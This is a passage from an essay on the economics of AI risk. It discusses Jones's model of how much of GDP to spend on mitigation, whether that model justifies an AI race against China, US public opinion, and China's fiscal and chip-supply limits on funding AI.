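Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent within a decade, so the risks Jones assumed are low by the standards of people who worry about AI causing extinction.

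Jones's evidence that a country might pay comes from the pandemic. Americans lost about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of those it infected. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison is also imperfect because much of the loss came from people staying at home to protect themselves, and nobody had to vote for a tax. Still, the episode suggests that slowing AI could count as spending in Jones's sense, since the country would pay for safety through lost output.

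Jones's model can't justify spending on an AI race. Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks only how much to spend on making it less dangerous. In his equations, every extra dollar lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. Buying more chips to build more powerful systems sooner might raise the risk, and the value the model places on life would then be a reason to pay not to build them. The 15.8 percent figure therefore doesn't support spending on a larger computing cluster.

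A supporter of racing could reply that the mortal risk is defeat, and that building faster reduces it. The formula would still apply, but η would have to be the spending's net effect on all the risks together. Suppose a programme cut the chance of a catastrophic defeat by a third of a percentage point, as Jones's baseline spending does for AI risk. If haste raised the chance of an AI disaster by the same amount, the programme would be worth nothing. If China matched the spending, the chance of defeat might not fall at all. The formula's value of life also applies to deaths, and losing an AI race might mean dependence or humiliation without mass killing. Racing could still be justified, but the case for it needs estimates that Jones doesn't provide.

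The polls suggest that the public would support mitigation more readily. Most Americans want AI to stay under human control, and spending on safety research or slower development would directly serve that goal. Spending on safety research would also be limited, though, by how few people know how to do it.

### China

Chinese people seem more worried about the United States than Americans are about China. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports a survey, conducted with Emory University, in which 73 percent of Chinese adults called the United States a threat to their country's national security, up from 61 percent in a small pilot a few months earlier. Of those who called it a threat, 83 percent cited Taiwan and 80 percent cited economics and trade. Yet 68 percent of all respondents thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation. The 73 percent is only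 loosely comparable with the 28 percent of Americans who called China an enemy in Pew's survey, because "threat" is a milder word than "enemy" and people living under censorship may give safe answers.

The Chinese government needs less consent. It controls the largest banks and many of the largest companies, and a 2010 national defence mobilization law allows it to requisition civilian resources in an emergency. It could also raise AI spending without cutting consumption much at first. Investment is more than 40 percent of China's GDP, and the property slump has left builders and steel mills short of work. Moving a quarter of that investment from housing and roads to data centres would redirect about 10 percent of GDP. However, official urban unemployment is only about 5 percent, with a much higher rate among young people.

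Debt constrains China less than the United States because most of China's lenders are Chinese and the state owns the main ones. But China's public debt is also above 100 percent of GDP if one counts, as the International Monetary Fund does, the companies that borrow on behalf of local governments.

China's supply limit is probably lower than America's. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced chips and the extreme ultraviolet machines that make them, so a Chinese programme would depend on domestic factories, smuggling and imports licensed by Washington. The Soviet government kept military spending near 15 percent of national output for years without needing voters' approval, but its factories could make nearly everything the army wanted. Chinese leaders could order a similar share of output for AI, but their chipmakers might be unable to use the money.
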